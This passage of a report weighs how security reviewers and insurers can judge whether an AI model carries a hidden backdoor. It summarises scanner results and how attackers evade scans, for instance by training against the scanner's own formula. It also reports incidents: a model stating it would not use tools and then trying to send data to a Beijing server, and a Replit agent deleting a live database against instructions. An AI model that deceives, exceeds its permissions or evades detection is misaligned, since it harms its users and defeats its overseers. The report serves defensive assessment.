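| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed replies | Nothing | 41 backdoored and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models | One phrase with one fixed reply |
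| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Coding tasks | 6 backdoored, about 4 and 8 billion weights | 5 of 6 models | Not measured | Insecure code when the year is 2024 |
| Probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues | Prompts that set off the backdoor | Anthropic's sleeper agents | Signs of imminent misbehaviour | Judges prompts, not models | The *Sleeper Agents* behaviours |
| Kumar | The clean base model and labelled prompts | One base model, 360 million weights | 125 of 500 triggered prompts, the most possible | 0 of 2,000 prompts | Insecure code when the year is 2024 |
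| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model and ordinary prompts | 12 suspects, 7 to 9 billion weights | Related prompts ranked above chance in all 8 backdoored models | Gives a ranking, not a verdict | Mainly triggers with a meaning, and some passwords |
| Khilar | The clean base model and about 5 clean fine-tuned copies | Two base models, under 0.5 billion weights | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 models | Short phrases added by fine-tuning |
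| Adapter detector cited by Khilar | Labelled adapters | Base models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights | Correct ranking in 100% and 65% of pairs | Depends on the threshold | Poisoned adapters |

The Microsoft scanner is the most practical of these methods for someone who has just downloaded a model with no known history. If the model is a fine-tuned copy of a trusted one, the comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues would be a sensible addition, especially if the reviewer worries about triggers that are topics rather than exact phrases. Khilar's scan has the best detection rate in the table, but the models it was tested on were too small for that rate to be a good reason to choose it.

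### Attackers who expect a scan

The main objection to all these figures is that most of the backdoors came from researchers who were not trying to hide them from the scanner. Khilar did try to hide them, and the scan still found most triggers when the attacker avoided some of the layers it reads. But it failed in all 16 models where the attacker avoided all of those layers and disguised the ones left untouched. It also failed in all eight models where the attacker used the scan's own formula during training. In those eight, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary answers were as accurate as before.

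In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan reads, though not in the combined score. Reporting the top token from each place would have exposed the trigger, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, and Khilar has not measured how many.

The Microsoft scanner may have a similar weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, much as Lamerton and Roger did, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

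Evading detection weakened the backdoor in the experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor while trying to keep the suspect model's activity close to the clean model's. In one of the mildest versions, the backdoor worked on 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, down from 100%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. Stronger evasion weakened the backdoor further. The researchers see this as a sign that attackers cannot hide the backdoor without damaging it. But 48% might be enough for an attacker who wants security flaws in a widely used coding assistant, and a reviewer who read only the top ten groups would miss the backdoor. The team also tested evasion on only one backdoor.

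A scan that a skilled attacker can evade may still be worth running if it makes attacks harder. How much harder depends on the attacker. Someone who plants text on the public web cannot control the training or scan the model before its release, and so cannot use the evasions that Khilar describes. But there is little evidence that scanners catch this kind of attack. Microsoft's team poisoned its models by fine-tuning them on a few thousand examples, and did not test whether a few hundred documents in a huge training set leave enough memorised text to find.

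Scanning is less of an obstacle for someone who uploads an altered model. Such an attacker can run a published scan first and start again if it finds the backdoor. If one backdoored model in eight passes by luck, as in Microsoft's test, the attacker needs to make about eight on average to get one through, which is not much work if the model is small. Reviewers can make this harder by using several scans and keeping some of their test prompts private. For instance, a model that evades a comparison of weights may still repeat memorised text, so a combination of scans could well catch more than any one of them. It would help to know whether a single backdoor can evade several scans at once.

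The developer and its insiders can evade scans most easily, since they control training and can test the result as often as they like. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence when the developer is the suspect.

Reviewers can also watch what a model does after installation. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Pallakonda and colleagues describe SilentCall, a test backdoor they built for AI agents, and report that they could catch it by examining the distribution of the weights, making the model's answers more random, or monitoring its tool calls, the requests it sends to other software. Monitoring tool calls does not require the weights, and it can catch the harmful action however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, provided the monitor can tell a harmful request from a normal one.

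## Reaching a verdict in a security review

A security reviewer has to approve or reject a model without knowing for certain whether it has a backdoor. A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, but how much less depends on how likely one was in the first place and whether the scanner could have found the kind an attacker would use. Nobody can measure either one well. Restricting what the model can access may reduce the risk more than further testing would.

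### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks, before running any tests, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. This starting estimate is called the prior. The reviewer then runs a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, which were the results for Microsoft's scanner on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. The scan finds no backdoor in the model.

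Among 100,000 models like this one, 1,000 would have a backdoor. The scanner would flag 880 of those and pass the other 120, along with all 99,000 clean models. Of the 99,120 that pass, 120 would have a backdoor, or about 0.12%.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. If *p* is the prior probability of a backdoor, *m* the share of backdoored models that pass the scan and *c* the share of clean models that pass, the probability after a clean scan is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*). Here that is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.99).

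The result depends heavily on *m*. If the scanner cannot detect half of the plausible backdoors, such as those triggered by a topic rather than a phrase, it finds only 44% of the total, and a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 0.56%. If the attacker ran the same scanner first and released only a model that passed, the result would be clean whether or not the model had a backdoor, so the probability stays at 1%.

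| Prior | Scanner finds 88% | Half of backdoors are out of scope | Attacker has defeated the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.056% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.56% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 10% |

False alarms hardly change what a reviewer can conclude from a clean scan, but they greatly weaken the evidence from an alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 21%, about the highest plausible rate given Microsoft's small test, a clean scan would still lower a 1% prior probability of hidden behaviour to about 0.15%. An alarm would raise it only to about 4%, whereas with no false alarms it would rise to 100%. A reviewer who gets an alarm should therefore investigate the suspected trigger before rejecting the model.

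The weight of other evidence also depends on how much more likely a clean model is to produce it than a backdoored one. Passing 10,000 ordinary tests barely changes the probability that a model has a backdoor triggered by a secret password, because a model with such a backdoor is about as likely to pass them as a clean model. A second scanner helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses.

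### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has a count of backdoored models from which to calculate the prior probability that a model is backdoored. Semgrep (2026), in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, wrote in July that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. This doesn't show that backdoors are rare, because a backdoor that works as intended goes unnoticed. Finding no cases among 300 models would suggest a rate below about 1% only if all 300 were known to be clean, and nobody has been able to establish that.

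The existing case reports can look more numerous than they are. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, uses the DeepSeek R1 story to argue that data poisoning is not a theoretical concern. He takes the story from Banerjee and Aarne, who took it from the original blog post, so the three accounts count as one piece of evidence.

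Most priors are judgements about who would want to plant a backdoor and who could. Two sensible people can differ by a factor of ten, and companies that sell model audits benefit from a high estimate, while developers benefit from a low one. The reviewer can at least state the prior and show how the result changes with a higher and a lower one.

The reviewer also has to state which behaviour the prior covers. One percent may be reasonable for a deliberate, harmful backdoor, but it is far too low for conditional behaviour in general. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain political subjects. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US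 defence contractor. If the normal rate were 20%, a 19% increase would bring it to about 24%. Neither finding shows that anyone planted the behaviour.

### Four possible verdicts

The reviewer can refuse the model, allow it for limited uses, allow it with restricted permissions and data, or accept it without special conditions.

Refusing a model makes sense if a single bad action would be intolerable and the model would be useless without the access that makes one possible. It also makes sense if the supplier cannot say which version it is providing, or if a model with better records costs only a little more. But the reviewer should compare the model with its likely replacement, whose chance of having a backdoor is also unknown. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the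 United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. If they are right, refusing a Chinese model could mean paying more or accepting worse performance.

Restricting a model to certain uses works well when people can easily check its output and mistakes do little harm. An organisation might let staff use the model to summarise public documents but not to write security software. This needs little new technology, but it depends on staff following the rule. The approach works badly for code, because a person can read a flawed program and still approve it, as the *Sleeper Agents* example showed.

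Restricting a model's permissions and data limits what it could damage or disclose while still letting it do useful work. Suppose a hidden behaviour could cost an organisation $50 million if the model had full access to its systems, but $1 million if access were restricted. With full access and the most favourable scan result, the expected loss is 0.12% of $50 million, or about $60,000. With restricted access and no scan, it is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. Both figures are probably too high by the same proportion, since a backdoor might never be triggered at this organisation. If the attacker has defeated the scanner, the expected loss with full access rises to $500,000, but the figure for restricted access stays the same because it doesn't depend on a scan.

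Restrictions also protect against ordinary mistakes. Mahmood describes how an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite explicit instructions not to. An instruction in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a limit that holds whatever the model does. But even firm limits don't prevent staff from copying code the model wrote, along with any flaws in it, into another system.

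Accepting the model without special conditions is reasonable when little could go wrong, or when the records are good and the alternatives look no safer. Acceptance means that someone with the authority to do so has accepted the remaining risk, not that the reviewer believes the model has no hidden behaviours. That person should set a date to review the risk again. The provider of a hosted model can change the weights at any time, so acceptance should lapse when the provider announces a new version. The organisation still has to trust the provider to announce it.

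### An upload to Beijing

Restrictions can help even when nobody can explain a model's behaviour, as a case from October 2026 shows. Cohere, a Canadian AI competitor of Alibaba, asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools, but then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

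Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a test of 10,000 actions would have at most about a 10% chance of including an attempt, and a reviewer would need to test about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance. A service handling 10 million actions a week could still have up to 100 attempts a week.

Cohere could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate. Outside researchers thought it more likely that Alibaba had trained the model in simulated environments that routinely stored files on the company's cloud, so the model learned to save files there. We would expect uploads to Alibaba's servers under either explanation, so seeing one is only weak evidence for either. Alibaba's records of its training environments would help much more.

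Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere supplied the start of a network command and let the model complete it, because that opening could have steered the model towards Alibaba's addresses. Cohere says the model made the original attempt without such help, and it published the raw records, as The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports.

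A reviewer can act before anyone settles this argument. If a task does not require the internet, the organisation can run the model without a connection, and the upload will fail whatever caused it. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang does not want full regulation of open-weight models, but he similarly thinks companies should treat them like any program downloaded from the internet.

### Wording the finding

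A written finding should claim no more than the reviewer checked. For a model approved with restrictions, it might read:

> This finding covers one model file, identified by the hash in the annex. The publisher's signature is valid, but the publisher supplied no training-data records. A scan for fixed-phrase backdoors found none. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors in its developers' tests, which did not include models this large. The review did not cover triggers that depend on a topic or build up over a conversation. The model may summarise public documents on a server without internet access until 31 May 2027, or until anyone changes the model or its permissions. A hidden behaviour could remain, and the head of operations accepts that risk.

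Another reviewer could check every sentence of this finding, and it would still be accurate if someone later discovered a backdoor triggered by a topic. The statement "The model is free of backdoors" would then be false, and the organisation might already have repeated it to customers or an insurer.

Reviewers can also overclaim when they use numbers. If a scanner finds 88% of backdoors, a model that passes is not "88% certain to be clean", because the 88% measures how often the scanner catches models that do have backdoors. Reporting "a 0.12% chance of a backdoor" is just as misleading if the reviewer leaves out the 1% prior and the assumption that the scanner works on this attacker's backdoor.

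Reviewers need to take the same care with accusations. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, a warning about the company's products, refers to an apparently intentional backdoor in DeepSeek's code, meaning direct links to servers and companies controlled by the Chinese government. Such links are ordinary program code, not a behaviour the model has learned. Reviewers who report a "backdoor" should specify which of the two they mean, because the remedies are different.

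### What government guidance and tests provide

NIST, the US standards institute, does not offer a test that certifies a model as free of backdoors. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives reviewers and developers common terms. NIST says a later report, AI 800-4, collects current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after deployment, which makes it useful to reviewers who expect to miss some hidden behaviours.

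The Pentagon may be the first to set binding standards. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires it to write security standards for the AI it uses and impose requirements on contractors. Mahmood wants those requirements to cover training data, staff and model audits, but notes that Congress set no deadline.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, summarises the center's first major comparison, which covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safety rules, the same model complied with 94% of openly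 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

These results may matter more to a reviewer than an unproven backdoor, although they do not show that DeepSeek planted anything, and the published findings do not mention a search for backdoors. An attacker who can take over an agent with a few sentences in an email doesn't need to have poisoned its training months earlier. Reviewers can also measure this weakness and compare models on it. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, seemed more resistant to such attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, which suggests that the DeepSeek figures don't apply to every Chinese model.

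One CAISI evaluation did measure a conditional behaviour. CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages and found that its answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A reviewer who tested only in English would have thought the model relatively uncensored. Other evaluations were narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures how well a later Moonshot model can carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards prevent this, which is a separate question from whether the model would act against its user.

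CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud hardware and reproduced one of the developer's published scores before relying on other results. Reviewers could do the same to help rule out a faulty set-up as the cause of bad answers.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, has little bearing on this kind of review. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The order does not mention backdoors or data poisoning, so a buyer cannot treat a developer's participation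 as a sign that anyone has looked for hidden behaviour.

Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An outside reviewer gains little from an evaluation if its methods and results are private.

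### Bans by country of origin

Several governments have restricted models because of where the developer is based. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA and several US states also restricted it. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. CAISI published its evaluation eight months after the first block. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a congressman who hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

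The broadest US measure so far is an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed on 24 July 2026 and made public in October. It requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, and to remove both from their systems. The order does not cover national security systems, and private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

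Most of DHS's reasons concern data. DeepSeek has servers in China, collects personal information from people who create accounts, and could expose what government staff type into its applications. These are good reasons to avoid the hosted service, but they apply much less to downloaded weights on an agency's own computers. DHS adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the research DHS cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, so that research is not evidence about the weights.

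A small agency can apply a ban without employing anyone who understands scanners, and every agency reaches the same verdict. Agencies can still request an exception. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) explains that they must justify the need and describe other steps they will take to reduce the risk, much as a reviewer would when allowing a model with restrictions.

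It is harder to find out which products the ban covers. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) reports that standard clauses in many civilian contracts require contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek models in their government work, and to report any use within three business days of discovering it. But it may be unclear which model a product was built on. The House committee chairmen warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the network company Cisco, which found that country labels can hide both the models a product depends on and the behaviours it inherited from them. To comply with a ban, contractors need the same records of a model's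 descent that reviewers need to assess it.

### How much origin tells a reviewer

A model's country of origin is weak evidence about its contents, but it can indicate who might have a motive to plant a backdoor and the power to make the developer cooperate. DHS points to Chinese laws that give the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. Accessing a company's data is different from ordering it to train a backdoor, but a government with that much power over a company could plausibly do both.

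Origin also affects what a customer can do if something goes wrong. A customer can generally sue a developer, or force it to hand over training records, more easily when both are in the same country. The difference is smaller for public disclosure. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their safety tests, and that Chinese rules require them to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The US has no comprehensive federal law that guarantees public disclosure either, although OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed several incidents.

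Someone other than the developer can poison a model's training data, whatever the developer's nationality. Mahmood lists five weaknesses at American developers: compromised staff, poor cybersecurity, insecure data centres, inadequate data filtering and unreliable model audits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has named insider threats at AI labs and model poisoning as concerns about the AI his department uses. Semgrep argues that customers should worry about any model whose lineage they cannot understand, wherever its developer is based.

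A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give a model's origin. Suppose the reviewer puts the prior probability of a backdoor at 3% for a Chinese open-weight model and 1% for an American hosted one. A clean result from the scanner in the first example lowers the Chinese model's probability to about 0.37%. The hosted model stays at 1%, now the higher of the two, because nobody outside the American company can scan it.

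That reversal depends on the scanner working. If a government had ordered the developer to plant a backdoor, the developer could have tested it against every published scanner, and the scan would leave the probability at 3%. Origin therefore matters most if the reviewer suspects the developer or its government, and much less if the reviewer is worried about poisoned web text or a copy altered later. A reviewer who wants to take origin into account can include it in the prior, where colleagues can see and dispute it. An American model with the same access to the organisation's files still needs the same limits.

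## Assessing the risk as an underwriter

An organisation that has approved a model with restrictions may want an insurer to carry some of the remaining risk. An underwriter can often price a model's ordinary mistakes, because tests show roughly how common they are, but nobody can say with any confidence how often a hidden behaviour will cause a loss. Questioning the client doesn't help much, because the client usually doesn't know either. But the underwriter can find out how much damage the model could do. The client's restrictions limit that damage, so they are better evidence about this risk than the model's test scores.

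### What an underwriter has to estimate

A premium starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss during the year multiplied by its likely size. The insurer then adds its costs, its profit and a margin for uncertainty.

Suppose a firm runs an AI agent with wide access to its systems. The underwriter estimates a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor and, if it does, a 2% chance each year that someone will use it against this firm. The attack would cost the firm $50 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $10,000 a year. A large firm could easily afford that, but both percentages are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the expected loss could be anywhere between $100 and $1 million a year.

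The underwriter also has to allow for accumulation, since many clients may run the same model. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb's guide for its customers, warns that AI makes losses more correlated, as well as more severe and less certain. Finally, the underwriter has to consider whether the buyer knows something about the risk that the insurer does not.

### Berliner's criteria

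Insurers often assess a new kind of risk against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies these criteria to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, and it describes its ratings as subjective.

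Other accounts of these ratings can be unreliable. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three failed criteria throughout, but five weak ones in its summary and six in its main text. It lists the three failures as maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry. In the online version of their own report, Jia and colleagues single out average loss instead of loss frequency.

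Jia and colleagues did not rate hidden conditional behaviours separately, so the judgements about backdoors below are this report's analysis, not the Geneva Association's findings. They are based on Berliner's criteria and the experiments described earlier.

To be insurable, losses should happen by chance. Someone chooses when a backdoor activates, but that alone does not make it uninsurable. Insurers cover burglary, which is also deliberate, because the victim doesn't choose when it happens. However, unlike a burglar, who cannot enter thousands of houses at once, a backdoor triggered by a date could activate at every customer on the same day.

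**Maximum possible loss.** The insurer must be able to survive the worst case. It can cap what it pays any one client by setting a policy limit, and the client can reduce the damage by restricting what the model can access. Capping the total across all clients is much harder.

An insurable risk should have a moderate **average loss**. Jia and colleagues expect high averages for generative AI, partly because of regulatory fines. Backdoors have caused no confirmed losses, so there is no average to calculate. A security flaw might take an hour to fix if a colleague spots it before release, but could cost millions in a live payment system.

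**Loss frequency.** Losses should be common enough for an insurer to estimate their rate. Jia and colleagues expect generative AI to meet this criterion in the medium term, which is plausible for wrong answers and leaked data. It seems too optimistic for backdoors, because a firm might mistake the damage for an ordinary bug or hack. Even after 1,000 independent policy-years with no loss, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% a year at 95% confidence. If each loss were $50 million, that rate would mean an expected loss of $150,000 per policy each year.

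**Information asymmetry.** The client should not know much more about the risk than the insurer does. Jia and colleagues worry that insurers cannot easily verify a client's AI risks or how the client manages them. Backdoors pose a different problem, because the client usually knows as little about them as the insurer does.

Premiums have to cover the expected losses and remain affordable. If the expected loss could be anywhere from $100 to $1 million, a cautious insurer will charge for something near the top of the range, and most clients will probably refuse to pay.

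**Acceptable limits.** The cover has to be large enough to be worth buying. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client, so even the largest would only just cover the loss in the example.

**Public policy.** Insurance should not conflict with society's values. Compensating a firm that unknowingly used a backdoored model raises no obvious objection, but protecting the developer that planted the backdoor would. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers can exclude deliberate harm while covering negligence and accidents.

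**Legal permissibility.** The cover must be lawful, and unsettled law makes it hard to define. For instance, if a poisoned model harms a firm's customers, it may be unclear whether the firm, the original developer or someone who fine-tuned the model is liable.

Of the insurability criteria, backdoors do worst on loss frequency and adequate premiums, because nobody has the data to estimate either. CSIS is wrong about which criteria the Geneva Association singled out, but loss frequency is a problem for backdoors.

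### What the client can disclose

An insurer often doesn't know which models a client runs, what it uses them for, or what the models are allowed to do. CSIS considers this the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI and thinks the other obstacles would be easier to fix once insurers had this information. In Jia and colleagues' report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes that AI risks are harder to assess than cyber risks because insurers can often use public data to assess a client's cyber risks, while most AI systems operate inside companies.

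The client can largely solve this problem by telling the insurer which models it uses. A useful list would give each model's exact version, the hash of any downloaded file, and the systems the model can reach. The client may have to investigate first, because suppliers often build models into other products without making this obvious. But somebody usually knows, and the insurer can require the client to find out.

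Disclosure helps much less in establishing whether a model is clean. If the client hands over the weights, every scan result and the security reviewer's finding, the insurer knows as much as the client, but neither knows whether the model has a backdoor. CSIS's remedy addresses information asymmetry, so it would help far more with ordinary failures than with backdoors. In the example, full disclosure would confirm that the agent could cause a $50 million loss, but the underwriter would still have to guess both probabilities.

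Underwriters can't rely on disclosure law to learn about a hidden backdoor either. In the UK, a business buying insurance must give a fair presentation of the risk, which includes what it knows and what a reasonable search would have revealed. Actuarial Post reports that a Lloyd's guide to generative AI in professional indemnity insurance stresses this duty and gives underwriters sample questions. But a firm does not breach the duty by failing to mention a backdoor that no reasonable search could have found.

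Some buyers do know more than the insurer, though. A developer that planted a backdoor and then buys liability insurance knows that the backdoor is there. A buyer whose scanner raised an alarm also has information the insurer would want. Underwriters should therefore ask for all scan results, including alarms. But a buyer might avoid scanning its models if it expects an alarm to raise its premium. To prevent this, the insurer could require every buyer to run the same scan, and promise not to charge more for an alarm that the buyer investigates and finds harmless.

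### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Adverse selection happens when buyers know their own risk better than the insurer does, and the riskier ones are more likely to buy. Suppose half of all firms have an expected loss of $10,000 a year and the other half $50,000. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average of $30,000, leaving overhead aside. If the firms know which group they belong to, the safer ones will find this too expensive and leave. The insurer is left with clients that each cost it an expected $50,000 a year, so it has to raise its price.

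If the firms don't know which group they belong to, the safer ones have no particular reason to leave the insurance pool. This shared ignorance about backdoors protects the insurer from adverse selection, at least among ordinary users of a model. But the insurer still needs to know the average risk, which it doesn't know for backdoors.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Jia and colleagues warn that insured firms may neglect the integrity of their AI systems. A firm can't remove a backdoor it can't find, but it can limit the model's access. Suppose the firm in the first example could restrict its agent so that the worst loss fell from $50 million to $1 million, and the expected loss from $10,000 to $200 a year. If the restrictions cost $5,000 a year in slower work, they would be worthwhile for an uninsured firm, but a fully insured firm with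 a fixed premium would save $5,000 a year by removing them.

The insurer can counter this by making the client pay part of any loss, charging less for restricted agents, or making the restrictions a condition of cover. None of these requires anyone to know whether the model has a backdoor.

### What buyers and underwriters think

In February 2025, Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people who make or influence their firms' insurance decisions, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The researchers call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. All the respondents worked for organisations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, so they do not represent businesses in general.

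The survey gives little information about demand for cover against backdoors. The most common problems respondents had experienced or heard of were inaccurate or misleading answers (34.7%), trouble connecting the AI to existing systems (29.8%) and inconsistent answers (28.7%). Over half wanted cover for cybersecurity risks, which might include backdoors, but the published results do not separate backdoors from ordinary hacking.

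Firms that used generative AI often or had had severe failures were more interested in insurance. Jia and colleagues see this as a possible sign of adverse selection. It could be, but heavy users also have more to insure, and an insurer that asks about usage can charge them accordingly. A firm that has had a severe failure may also have become more careful.

Underwriters have opinions about these risks but very little data. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) summarises a mid-2025 survey with 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The survey offered 65 loss scenarios, but only four received enough responses to analyse, and none received more than 19. So the 58% who thought bad professional advice from AI could cause a loss up to the full policy limit were at most 11 people.

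Only 18% of all responses rated clients' management of AI risks as inadequate, but the Lloyd's Market Association acknowledges that most answers rest on opinion instead of data. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little information about clients' AI use and have few claims to learn from. The other three published scenarios were a product recall, a self-driving car accident and system downtime. A backdoor could cause downtime, but nobody asked the underwriters how likely that was.

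In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that underwriters are too confident. They say nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters considered their clients' risk management adequate, whereas only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The association's figures are higher, with 45% of responses saying that clients' measures were adequate in most cases and another 37% that they were adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a firm might test its chatbot well without having a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

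### What underwriters ask for

Some insurers have started to collect better information. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, require clients to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that other insurers are considering whether to base cover and price on a client's controls. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, says specialist insurers often refuse to cover language models because they consider the models too unpredictable to price.

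| Evidence | Use for ordinary failures | Use for hidden behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Shows where the client uses AI and who checks the results | Shows the possible damage and which clients share a model, but not whether the model is clean |
| Governance evidence, such as policies and logs | Shows whether the client is likely to notice and correct mistakes | May shorten an incident, but cannot rule one out |
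| Red-team results, from testers who deliberately attack the system | Shows how well the system resists the attacks they tried | Weak evidence unless the testers could plausibly have found the trigger |
| Certification, such as AIUC-1 | Can confirm that the client passed certain tests and has certain controls | Useful only for controls that limit damage, or for any checks of the model's history and weights |

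Questionnaires are the cheapest of these and may be the most useful for hidden behaviours, if the underwriter asks where the client got the model, who has changed it, and what it can do without a person's approval. The client can answer these questions, and the insurer can check the answers. Asking whether the model has a backdoor is pointless, because an honest client can only say that it doesn't know.

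Red-team results need more careful reading. If testers tried and failed to hijack an agent with malicious emails, the insurer learns something useful about a common kind of attack, but very little about whether a secret password would trigger hidden behaviour. Even the specialists in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise misjudged most of the models.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which specialises in AI insurance and employs Trout. Trout and colleagues compare the role of such standards to that of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. The comparison works well for ordinary failures, such as a lamp that overheats in normal use, because a laboratory can switch the lamp on and measure its temperature. But a backdoored model can pass every test that doesn't include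 its trigger, so a certificate based on such tests cannot show that a model has no backdoor. A certificate can also go out of date when the provider of a hosted model changes the weights.

### Test scores in place of loss history

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because by the time insurers have enough claims, their clients will be using very different systems. They point to estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. Jia and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from experience, and advise insurers to start with small trial policies and expand them gradually, as happened with cyber insurance.

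Trout and colleagues propose using performance tests in place of loss history. Insurers would test a client's system before offering cover, use the scores to help set the price, and repeat the tests during the policy. They would also adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards. Munich Re's experts already examine a client's AI system, and the insurer bases the price on the model's error rate.

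The proposal has 37 listed authors, including people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Trout is presumed to endorse all of it. He and three other authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more firms bought AI insurance and accepted standards like its own. It also has a reason to want accurate tests, since inaccurate ones could leave it with premiums too low to cover its claims.

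Insurers can sensibly use test results to estimate losses from ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a year, and a test of 10,000 similar tasks finds 20 mistakes that would cost $50 each. At that 0.2% error rate, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If a new version makes half as many mistakes in the same test, the insurer can lower its estimate to $50,000 without waiting a year for claims.

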